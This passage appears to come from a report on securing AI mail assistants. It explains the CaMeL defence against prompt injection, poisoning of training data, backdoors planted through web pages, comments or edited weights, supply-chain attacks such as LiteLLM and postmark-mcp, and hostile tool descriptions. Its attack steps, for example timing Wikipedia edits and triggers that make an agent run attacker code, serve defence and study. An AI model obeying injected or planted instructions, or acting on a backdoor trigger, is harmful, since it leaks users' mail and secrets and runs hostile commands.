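CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, is designed to fix this flaw. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

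Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant, "Find the document our client asked for in this morning's email and send it to the address they gave." A stranger posing as the client wrote that email. The stranger asks for a delivery schedule in the visible text and for another client's contract in a hidden paragraph.

1. The privileged model sees the employee's request and the available tools, but not the email. It writes a program along these lines:

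```
email = find_email("client", "this morning")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document?", email)
address = ask_quarantined("Which address?", email)
document = get_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and labels the email as text from an outside sender.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and obeys the hidden paragraph. It can't search the mailbox or send anything, because it has no tools. But it can return the name of the other client's contract and the stranger's address.
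4. The interpreter gives both values the label of the email they came from. It then fetches the contract and labels it with the people allowed to read it, who are the company's staff and the other client.
5. Before running the last line, the interpreter calls the policy for sending mail. This policy allows an attachment only if the recipient may read it. The stranger isn't on the list, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee to decide.

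In the notation used earlier, the privileged model's output depends on s and u but not on r, so planted text can't add a step to the plan. A legitimate step might still use a hostile value, and the labels and policies address this danger. They also partly restore Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since the assistant no longer has to treat every address as if the employee had supplied it.

The policies are ordinary code. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes each one as a function that examines a tool call and its values, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason. A more persuasive email can fool the quarantined model more often, but it can't change the list of people allowed to read a contract.

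### How many tasks CaMeL still solves

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that researchers often use to measure these defences. It has four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. It contains 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security tests. Ordinary code checks the final state of the mailbox, calendar or bank account, so planted text can't manipulate the result as it might if a language model were the judge.

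AgentDojo measures how many tasks an agent completes when there is no attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. The first figure matters because an agent could stop every attack by refusing every task.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks and completed about as many tasks as an agent without it. But Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness in banking. Both results can be true because banking has only 16 of the 97 tasks, so solving half as many of them would reduce the total by at most eight.

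The checks can block or interrupt legitimate tasks. In one of the banking tasks, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number must come from that file. Because an outsider may have written the file, the account number gets the same label whether the bill is genuine or forged, so a strict policy would have to refuse the payment or ask the user.

AgentDojo may also favour fixed plans. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks that require an agent to revise its plan and sometimes to follow helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop page's explanation of how to claim a discount. An agent that ignores every such instruction is safer but will fail some of these tasks.

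### Objections and attempts to lower the cost

The most obvious drawback is extra computation. *ToolFence* attributes CaMeL's delays to long programs, rewriting after errors, the interpreter and additional calls to the quarantined model. Willison mentions a partial remedy from the CaMeL paper, using a smaller model to read untrusted text, because extracting an address is easier than planning. That model could run on the user's own machine, which would keep her mail from the larger model's supplier.

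Lost usefulness is harder to fix. Many systems that track where data came from treat an agent as untrusted once it reads an outside document, along with everything it does afterwards. The agent may then be unable to finish an innocent task. *APPA* (2026) has the agent read the document in a temporary branch, which can return information to the main task only in a limited form. In the paper's own tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The agents kept between 64.2 and 91 percent of their usefulness, so the loss was still considerable at the lower end.

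Garby and Gordon proved that, under stated conditions, untrusted data in their system can't influence results the system treats as trusted. Their agent solved about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. If this holds for other tasks, strict tracking of untrusted data needn't halve an agent's usefulness.

Many of these designs rely on a person to decide when a policy can't. But people who see too many requests start to approve them without thinking, and Willison gives the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email when he was tired and jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even an attentive user could miss data hidden in invisible characters. Reviewing a draft is harder still for someone who uses the assistant by voice.

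CaMeL can reduce the number of approval requests because it needs approval only when a value fails a policy. Its labels could also make each request more informative, so that an employee sees "Send this contract to an address taken from an outside email?" instead of "Send email?" Neither change helps much if ordinary work breaks the policies several times an hour.

Someone also has to write those policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such rules and hopes for good defaults. The task is easier for a company than for a private user, because the company's mail server and document store already record who may read what. *CaMeLoT* proposes checking the rules against a program before it runs, so that developers can find conflicts before they affect anyone.

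*SPA* (2026) also checks the complete plan in advance and extends the protection across several requests. It saves results with their labels, so a note based on a stranger's email still carries the stranger's label when the assistant uses it a week later. This addresses the gap that memory leaves in the Rule of Two. The planning model makes only one attempt at each request and receives no feedback on why a plan failed, which prevents hostile data from influencing a second attempt. A user may therefore have to reword a legitimate request that the check rejects.

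None of these designs can verify that a permitted value is true. If the contractor's false returns policy is in a document that clients may read, the assistant can send it to the right client without breaking a rule. A stricter policy could block any text that a contractor has edited, but then the assistant couldn't use much of the company's shared material. Labels at least let the application name the source beside the claim, so an employee can check it.

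CaMeL also treats everything in the employee's request as trusted. If she copies a paragraph from a web page into the chat, any instruction hidden in it reaches the privileged model before that model writes the plan. The interpreter treats the paragraph as text from the employee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note the same weakness in other designs that plan first. An application could reduce the risk by treating pasted text as a document and sending it to the quarantined model.

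## Writers of training data

A stranger becomes a writer of training data if the company fine-tunes the mail assistant's model on correspondence that includes the stranger's email. An attack made this way is called data poisoning, and its effects stay in the model's parameters even if the company later deletes the email.

The contractor's false returns policy shows how poisoned training data differs from planted content. If a shared document says that clients have 90 days to return a product, it misleads the assistant only when a search returns that document, and the company can correct it in a minute. Suppose the contractor also wrote fifty old replies that gave clients the same figure, and the company fine-tuned the model on them. The model may now give any employee the 90-day figure, with no document to cite as its source.

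OWASP's *Development-time threats* nevertheless recommends protecting retrieval collections with the same controls as training data, because both shape the model's behaviour.

### Who can write to the data

Anyone who can publish a web page, edit a wiki or post a comment may contribute to pre-training data, but the developer decides which pages to collect and filters out many of them.

Fewer people write fine-tuning data. Developers often hire contractors to write the examples, and an attacker could get a job as one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is less research on how practical this is than on attacks through the web. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on 100 poisoned examples learned to treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

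In preference training, the people who compare answers can attack without writing anything. A rater could choose the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the request and judge honestly otherwise. Researchers have used such ratings to make a model comply with harmful requests that contain the phrase. Some developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a second model that predicts people's choices. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, cites a study that found this method, called direct preference optimisation, surprisingly easy to poison. Simple searches for unusual data didn't stop the attacks.

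Users become writers of training data when a provider trains on their conversations. In an example from OWASP, someone creates fake accounts and posts favourable reviews of a product so that a system that learns from them recommends it more often. The limits on accounts that slow down a jailbreaker also restrict how much one person can add to the next training set.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

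Targeted poisoning changes what a model does with a chosen subject or input. The false returns policy is an example, and an employee who knows the real policy could discover the error by asking an ordinary question. A backdoor stays hidden until a trigger, such as a rare string or a particular phrase, appears in the context.

Both result from ordinary training. The developer adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next:

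L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(y | x)

The sum covers every example in the training data D, where each example is a text x followed by a text y. In a backdoor example, x contains the trigger and y is the behaviour the attacker wants. Training lowers the loss on these examples by making that behaviour more likely after the trigger. If the trigger is a string that appears nowhere else in D, no clean example trains the model to respond to it differently. The model can therefore learn to associate the trigger with the behaviour without becoming noticeably worse at anything else.

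If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, the attacker doesn't need to plant it later. But if the phrase is common in the training data, clean examples will teach the model to treat it normally, so the attacker may need more poisoned examples.

### Expired domains and wiki snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two practical ways an outsider could do so.

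The first uses expired domain names. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, because storing and sharing the content would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants such a dataset has to download the content from each address, sometimes years after the dataset's maintainers compiled the list. By then, some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy one and put different content at the listed address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive it.

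Carlini and colleagues examined ten image datasets, most of them with captions. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of each for no more than $60 a year by buying expired domains that had hosted its images. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images. To see how many people an attacker could reach, the researchers bought some of these domains and recorded the requests that arrived, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

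They also trained an image model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025 percent of the total. All 1,000 came from domains that an attacker could have bought for a total of $1,000. The model then misclassified a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had used this attack and found none.

Buying a domain to change its content works less well against the text that most language models learn from. Common Crawl distributes saved copies of pages, so buying a domain after the crawl doesn't change the copy that a developer downloads. The attacker would have to own the domain when the crawler visits.

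The second route goes through Wikipedia, which asks developers to download periodic snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit stays in a snapshot permanently if it is present when the article is copied. An attacker therefore needs to know when the article will be copied. English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could use earlier snapshots to predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes.

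They then compared these predictions with records of how long editors took to undo bad edits. About 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour. From both, they estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5 percent of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was higher, at 8.2 percent, partly because smaller snapshots are easier to predict. Editing is free, unlike buying domains. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

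### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small part of modern pre-training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that covers much more of the web, which is to post comments on other people's pages. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own text and ran the pages through the filters of a real training dataset. For a page chosen at random from Common Crawl, the chance that an attacker's comment reaches the training data is

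P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

or 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, which is about 0.13 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset and tried pages at random would have to visit about 190,000. Most of those visits would fail because the page doesn't take comments. If the attacker tried only pages that do, the chance per page would rise to about 4 percent, and around 6,300 comments would be enough.

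That estimate is optimistic for the attacker because it assumes that moderators leave the comments up and that the crawler visits every page that has one. The method also depends on how a page displays third-party text. Graf and colleagues found that advertisements don't work, because their content isn't in the text that crawlers save.

### The 250-document study

The number 250 comes from a study that Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so on that assumption an attacker would need more poisoned data to attack them. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training models of four sizes from scratch, with 20 training tokens per parameter.

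The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. To make a poisoned document, the researchers took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, added the trigger, and followed it with 400 to 900 random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They trained every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

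The researchers tested each model on 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what the model wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and it is very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, where the average increase in perplexity at the end of training was more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

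The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model learned from, but only 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion for the largest:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that was poisoned | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
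| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents for the largest model. Judging by the loss formula, 250 were enough because the additional clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken its link to the gibberish.

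Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, so a company can't make the mail assistant's fine-tuning safe just by adding more of its own correspondence.

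Readers may infer too much from the main experiment's headline number. Gibberish is easy to teach and does limited harm. Anthropic cautions that it isn't clear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Earlier work had found such behaviour harder to plant. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so they never had to get past a crawler or a filter. Anthropic considers getting documents into the data the main obstacle for real attackers, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. The 250 documents are also not equivalent to 250 comments, since the comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged fewer than 40 words.

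### From gibberish to actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more harmful backdoor, which made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer.

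Researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. One showed a conversation in which an assistant responds to a trigger with a harmful command. The other described the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose, like system documentation. The researchers also compared a rare string with an ordinary trigger, any file path containing a certain company's name. Employees of that company would set off the ordinary trigger with their own requests.

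Hu and colleagues let the agent try each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. When the poison was written as prose and made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts in the largest model, and the rare string on 10.5 percent. When the poison was written as example conversations, the rates fell to 3.2 percent and zero. They suggest that the model learns the content of the prose as fact, and that later training doesn't correct it.

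Counting 32 tries as one makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a rate of 92.7 percent would require only about an 8 percent chance of success on each try. Even that chance is serious for an agent that receives thousands of requests.

A poison rate of 0.1 percent is also about 500,000 documents by the study's own figures, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document study. The researchers tried smaller amounts with the rare string, training one model for each. The attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of prompts with 2,500 documents but only 0.8 percent with 50,000, so chance affected these results more than the amount of poison did. The agent never ran the harmful command on the same tasks without the trigger. A few thousand documents can therefore create a dangerous backdoor that occasionally works, but nobody has shown that a few hundred can create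 a reliable one.

### Do backdoors survive later training?

If fine-tuning and safety training removed backdoors, poisoned web pages would matter much less. The evidence is mixed.

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their pre-training backdoors didn't survive later training. Hu and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as evidence that such backdoors do survive. The TrojAI report describes a 2024 experiment that poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training data with four aims. Gibberish, false beliefs and prompt leaking all lasted through fine-tuning and preference training. The fourth effect, answering harmful requests, lasted less well, perhaps because safety training works directly against it.

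The best-known evidence that backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned models to behave badly under certain conditions, for example by inserting security flaws into code, and found that safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. It persisted most in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Because the researchers had full control of the models they fine-tuned, the results are little evidence of what a stranger could achieve with web pages. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tested several earlier attacks, including this one, and reports that none survived both renewed safety training and advanced defences.

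Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence about web pages. In the largest model, their ordinary trigger succeeded 92.0 percent of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Its success rate was low before fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested the base model could therefore miss the backdoor.

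It isn't clear whether poisoning persists more in larger models. In the same study, the attack's success rate after all the training rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 92.7 percent in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they poisoned models to prefer one company over its rival. Fine-tuning left about 40 percent of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but less than 15 percent in one with 709 million. Their poison had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning examples may have weakened the preference more easily than they could weaken a response to a particular file path. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so it isn't safe to assume that either trend continues in those.

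The way a backdoor enters a model also affects whether safety training removes it. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) altered a small model's parameters directly. The backdoor still worked more than 60 percent of the time after safety training if the attacker had made the change gradually during training, but safety training erased it if the attacker had made the whole change at the start. A developer who doesn't know how a backdoor got in can't assume that routine safety training will remove it.

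### Knowing where the data came from

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who wrote it, and when the developer collected it. It lets a developer find everything a hostile source contributed and work out which models were trained on it, but it doesn't stop poisoning. OWASP notes that the records have to cover several organisations, because one firm may collect data, another label it and a third train the base model. A record that names only the website is too coarse, because the developer can't use it to separate a trustworthy article from a stranger's comment below it.

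Hashes protect data against changes made after someone has checked it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The maintainers of a dataset can publish a hash for each item, and anyone who downloads the item can recompute the hash and discard the item if the two don't match. This blocks the attack through expired domains. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now publish hashes.

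Harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter a hash. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Hashes also offer no protection against text that was already hostile when the maintainers collected it, such as a poisoned comment on a web page, because that text will match its hash.

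A defence against the attack on wiki snapshots has to be based on timing. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, attackers couldn't tell when to make an edit. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so Carlini and colleagues estimate that the random order would protect about 90 percent of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The company with the mail assistant could similarly leave recent mail out of its fine-tuning data, which gives staff time to report fraudulent messages. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no editors and no trusted earlier copy for comparison.

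### Filters and limits on sources

Developers already filter web text for quality, which incidentally removes a lot of poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, simple rules about length and repetition kept 28.8 percent of pages with comments. A language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of what was left. But the filters treated hostile comments much like ordinary ones. Of pages with planted comments, 5.5 percent survived, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments.

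Random gibberish should be easier to filter out than the ordinary technical prose that Hu and colleagues used. A filter also has to be extremely good to defeat an attacker who needs only a fixed number of documents. If it removes a share f of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs n in the training data has to supply

n / (1 − f)

If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data, a filter that catches 99 percent of them forces the attacker to post 25,000. That would stop someone writing them by hand, but perhaps not someone who generates them with a language model and posts them automatically.

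Developers can make an attack harder by limiting how much training data they take from any one source. If a developer accepts at most ten documents from each website, an attacker who wants to plant 250 documents needs 25 websites. The limit should apply to the amount of text as well as the number of documents, or the attacker can write longer documents. An attacker can still get around the limit by posting comments on thousands of websites that belong to other people.

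A limit per identity works better when new identities are hard to get. The mail company could set its limit per paying client, but it shouldn't set one per email address, because a stranger can create as many addresses as they like. It could also train only on text that its own staff wrote, after removing any messages quoted in their replies. This would exclude all of the stranger's words, though an employee who believed a false claim in an email might still have repeated it in a reply.

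OWASP also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that much larger amounts of clean data barely weakened their attacks, which is evidence against relying on this defense.

### Testing and retraining

Ordinary tests can catch targeted poisoning if they include questions about the targeted subject. They are poor at finding backdoors, because the test questions almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The largest poisoned models in the study by Hu and colleagues scored 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model.

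Unlike someone who obtained a finished model from elsewhere, a developer can search the training data as well as test the model. OWASP describes training several models on random selections of the data and comparing how they respond to each example. An example that only some of the models have learned from may stand out. Training several models is feasible for a small fine-tuning set but would be extremely expensive for pre-training. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model.

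Retraining has to start from a version of the model that was never trained on the poisoned data. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the mail company can repeat the fine-tuning on a saved copy of the original open-weight model, which is fairly cheap. If it was in the pre-training data, the company can't fix the problem itself and may have to switch to another model. Further training on clean data costs less than retraining, but in the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues it weakened the backdoor only slowly.

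Because none of these measures can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent is about to do. However well a trigger is hidden, the agent still has to run a command, and the application can refuse any command that isn't on an approved list or ask a person to confirm it. Designs such as CaMeL also offer some protection because the planning model never reads incoming mail, so a rare string in a stranger's email can't activate a backdoor in that model. But if the trigger is an ordinary phrase, the employee could activate the backdoor by happening to type it in her own request. The poisoned model could then write a harmful plan from the start, and only the policies on each tool call could block it.

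## Suppliers of models, packages and tools

A supplier provides a component of the system, such as a model's parameters, a software package or a tool. Unlike a stranger who sends an email, a supplier can attack the system because the mail company chose to install its component and gave that component the access it needs to work. A poisoned model reaches the company as a finished file. The company can't examine the data the model was trained on, and whoever provided the file may also have altered it after training.

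The hostile component may come from a supplier in one of three situations:

- A malicious supplier builds the component to do harm, or adds the harm in an update once people rely on it.
- A compromised supplier is honest, but an attacker has stolen its publishing credentials and releases a hostile version under its name.
- An impostor publishes a component under a name that customers associate with a trusted company.

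A supplier's good reputation doesn't protect against the second situation, because the reputation is deserved. Checking signatures exposes most impostors, but a malicious supplier can sign its own work.

### Code that runs whatever the model does

When a developer installs a package, an installer downloads it from a registry, along with any other packages it needs. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. A package's code runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so a package inside the mail assistant could copy the passwords and keys the assistant uses to reach other services.

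A model file can contain code. Many older models use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding a program's data. Those instructions can include a call to almost any function on the machine. An attacker can add such a call to a model file, and Python will run it while loading the parameters, before the model reads any input. The model may still work normally afterwards. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the loader has no code to execute.

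A model download can be unsafe even if its parameters are stored in a safe format. OWASP points out that a model usually comes with several other files, including settings, a vocabulary and sometimes its own program code, and that a change to any of them could be malicious. These files often include the chat template, and an attacker who altered it could insert a sentence into every context without changing the parameters.

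### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets developers call more than 100 model services through one interface. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* puts its lifetime downloads at over 480 million. In March 2026, attackers released two hostile versions without changing LiteLLM's public source code:

1. On March 19, they compromised Trivy, a security scanner that other software projects run on their own code. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to this point.
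2. LiteLLM's automated build used Trivy to look for vulnerabilities and always fetched the latest version. The hostile scanner copied the build's credentials and sent them to the attackers.
3. On March 24, the attackers used stolen credentials to upload two new versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process.
4. The new versions searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. They sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

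One version also contained a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts, so code in the file could run even if no program on the machine used the package.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the hostile versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry quarantined them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for only about 40 minutes. The longer period fits the download count better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes even if every one had fetched a hostile version. The download count is not a count of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

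Over the longer period there would have been about 258,000 installations, so roughly 46 percent received a hostile version. PyPI concludes from a similar calculation that 40 to 50 percent of installations fetch whichever release is latest. The others had specified an earlier version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software with everything it needs to run, was also unaffected because it specified the version of every package.

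### The postmark-mcp connector

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced by Anthropic that lets an application offer outside tools to a model. A program that provides these tools is called an MCP server. In September 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let assistants send email through Postmark, a mail delivery service. Postmark was not involved and had not published its own connector on npm.

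Koi, the security company that reported the attack, found that the publisher had copied Postmark's public code. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also identifies version 1.0.16 as the first malicious one.

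The model could not have noticed the extra recipient, because the connector added it after the model had produced an ordinary request to send an email. A policy like those in CaMeL would have checked only the recipient that the model supplied, and would have approved the call.

Koi describes the developer of postmark-mcp as respected and says his tool had been reliable for months before he betrayed its users. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* gives a much shorter history, with the first version published on September 15, the last on September 17, and the package gone from npm by September 25. Two days is too short to earn much trust, so the dates fit an impostor who planned the theft from the start better than an honest developer who changed his mind.

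The scale is uncertain as well. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth of them represented active users, and estimated that 300 organisations were sending the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email company, reported 1,643 downloads in total before the connector was removed from npm. Neither download count shows how many people sent real mail through the connector. Installed copies kept working after the removal, so users had to delete them themselves.

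A connector can be malicious even when it comes from the genuine company. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists as malicious three versions of a connector published on npm under the software company Postman's own name. The entry links them to reports of a November 2025 campaign that compromised packages from several well-known organisations.

### Hostile tool descriptions

In both main cases, ordinary code did the harm, but a tool's supplier can also attack through text. A model needs information about a tool to use it, so the connector provides the tool's name, a description of what it does and a list of the details that a request must include. The application usually puts all of this into the context before the model chooses what to do.

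Suppose the description of the calendar tool says that the model must first search the mailbox for recent contracts and include their contents in the "notes" field of any calendar request. An attack of this kind would work as follows:

1. The employee asks about next Tuesday. The application adds the description to the context without showing it to her.
2. If the model follows the description, it searches the mailbox with another tool, one that the calendar's supplier doesn't control.
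3. The model puts the contracts into the notes field of its calendar request.
4. The connector receives the request and passes the notes to its supplier.

A connector with access only to the calendar would thus obtain mail through the model. The description could also influence the model when the employee isn't using the calendar, because it is in the context either way.

Designs that protect a planning model from outside text don't automatically solve this. In CaMeL, the privileged model doesn't see incoming mail, but it has to know which tools are available. A hostile tool description could therefore influence the plan. The interpreter's policies could still block the transfer if they treat the calendar's supplier as an outside recipient, but developers may forget to include that rule for a tool they installed themselves.

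Tool results also let a supplier put text in the model's context. A company can read a tool's description before approving it, but the results arrive while the assistant is working. The company should treat results as untrusted input even when it trusts the supplier, because they may include text that strangers wrote.

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Reviewers have to read the instructions as carefully as the programs, because an agent may act on either.

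### Checks on packages and connectors

Pinning means specifying the exact version of a component instead of accepting the latest one. A version number alone doesn't guarantee the same file, so PyPI recommends a lock file that also records each package's hash. The installer can then reject a file that has changed. A pinned version misses later security fixes, so the company still has to update it deliberately.

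PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. This gives researchers time to find malicious code. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were available for a few hours, but not from postmark-mcp, which may have stayed available for eight days after malicious code was added. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because delaying them leaves known flaws unpatched.

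A digital signature links a release to the holder of a secret key. A related record, called an attestation, can show which build process produced the release. The attackers who uploaded malicious releases of LiteLLM bypassed its normal process, so the absence of an expected attestation could have revealed the tampering. After the attack, LiteLLM adopted a publishing method that supports attestations and began signing its container images. These checks help only if customers require them, and they can't distinguish a legitimate release from one made by an attacker who took over the build process.

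An inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists every component, its version and its source. It helps a company find out quickly whether it is affected by an attack, though it doesn't stop the attack. Many developers may have installed LiteLLM without knowing it, because another package required it. Koi argues that connectors are especially likely to be missing from inventories, since developers add them on their own. A useful inventory for the mail assistant would include its model, adapters, chat template, connectors and packages.

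A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files a component can read and which addresses it can contact. It could have kept LiteLLM's hostile code away from most secrets and blocked the attackers' address. But LiteLLM needs the keys to the model services it calls, so a sandbox can't hide those. A sandbox would also have done little to stop postmark-mcp, which stole mail through the service it was supposed to use.

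Tool descriptions need their own review, since a scan for malicious code won't find malicious instructions written in ordinary language. The company can record a hash of each description when it approves a tool and require a new review if the hash changes. This is particularly important for a connector that runs on its supplier's servers, because the supplier can change both the code and the description without the company installing an update. OWASP also says companies should keep credentials in a separate store that the agent can't read.

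The following judgements are inferences from how each attack worked:

| Defence | Hostile LiteLLM versions | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Backdoor already in a supplied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version with a hash | Protects users of earlier versions | Protects users of earlier versions | No help |
| Three-day delay | Effective | Too short | No help unless someone finds the backdoor in time |
| Signature or attestation | Could reveal the unusual upload | Could show that Postmark didn't publish it | Confirms who supplied the model |
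| Inventory | Helps find affected machines | Helps find affected machines | Helps find affected applications |
| Sandbox | Limits which secrets the code can steal | Little help | Limits what the model can do |
| Review of tool descriptions | No help | No help | No help |

### Hidden behaviour in the parameters

A reviewer can find the line in postmark-mcp's code that adds a recipient, but a backdoored model has no such line. Its response to a trigger comes from calculations on its weights, a large set of numbers, and the program that runs the model performs the same kinds of calculation with or without a backdoor. A scan can show that a safetensors file contains no executable code, and a hash can confirm that it is the file the supplier released, but neither check establishes how the model behaves.

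LiteLLM could also check its earlier releases by comparing them with the public source code. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to repeat its training on the original data. Few suppliers publish everything this requires, and few customers could afford the computation.

An attacker can create a backdoor by changing very few of a model's parameters. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 0.0002 percent of the 2.78 billion parameters in Phi-2, or between 5,000 and 6,000 of them. The edit took 332 seconds and made the model produce a fixed word after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

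Eight prompts are too few to show that the model behaved normally on everything else, and a fixed word is much simpler than a harmful action. A backdoor edited into GPT-2, a much smaller model, changed the predictions about 61,300 times as much as the one in Phi-2, as measured by KL divergence. This measure compares all the probabilities that two models give to the next token, not just the most likely one.

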